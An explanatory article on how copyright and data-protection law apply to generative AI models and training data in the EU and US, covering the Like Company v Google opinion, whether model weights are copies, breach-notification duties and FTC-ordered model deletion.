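The EU's Court of Justice has its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*, but may not use it to decide what model weights contain. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which doesn't bind the court, the court's adviser recommends treating the questions about training as inadmissible because nothing shows that Google trained its Gemini models on the Hungarian publisher's articles. Szpunar discusses those questions anyway, but calls some of his views provisional. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026)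 summarises his advice that a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when it retrieves online press articles and reuses them in its answers.

US courts face more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper find little in the copyright statute or earlier cases to settle whether a model's weights are copies. They predict that courts applying current law will most likely find a copy of a particular work in a model only if that work is easy to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy.

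If the retailer rents its model, the Munich rulings mainly concern the model's supplier. If the retailer instead runs an open-weight model on its own server in Germany, it stores the weights itself and could face the same claim. Neither ruling decides whether weights contain personal data. Copyright protects creative expression, which a customer's address lacks, but the GDPR can cover an address even if the model inferred it incorrectly.

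### Duties in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. All 50 states have breach-notification statutes, but these usually apply only to specified kinds of data, such as a name together with a social security number, a driving licence number or the details needed to use a bank account. In the EU, the retailer would have to report the theft of 3,000 order histories, but in many states it might not have to notify anyone if the records contained only names, addresses and purchases.

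California's statute covers unencrypted data that an unauthorised person has acquired or is reasonably believed to have acquired. A company therefore can't wait for proof if a suspected training-data leak involves data such as social security numbers. Since the start of 2026, companies have generally had 30 days from discovering a breach to tell the people affected.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include breaking a promise to keep customers' data private. In 2023 it opened an investigation of OpenAI that included questions about a ChatGPT bug. The bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and, in some cases, their payment details. The FTC demanded information from OpenAI, but this did not mean it had found that the company broke the law.

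The FTC has required companies to delete models as well as data. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' photographs without properly obtaining their consent. The EDPB's opinion gives European regulators a similar option. A retailer that trains a model on its customers' conversations without proper legal grounds could therefore lose the model in either jurisdiction.
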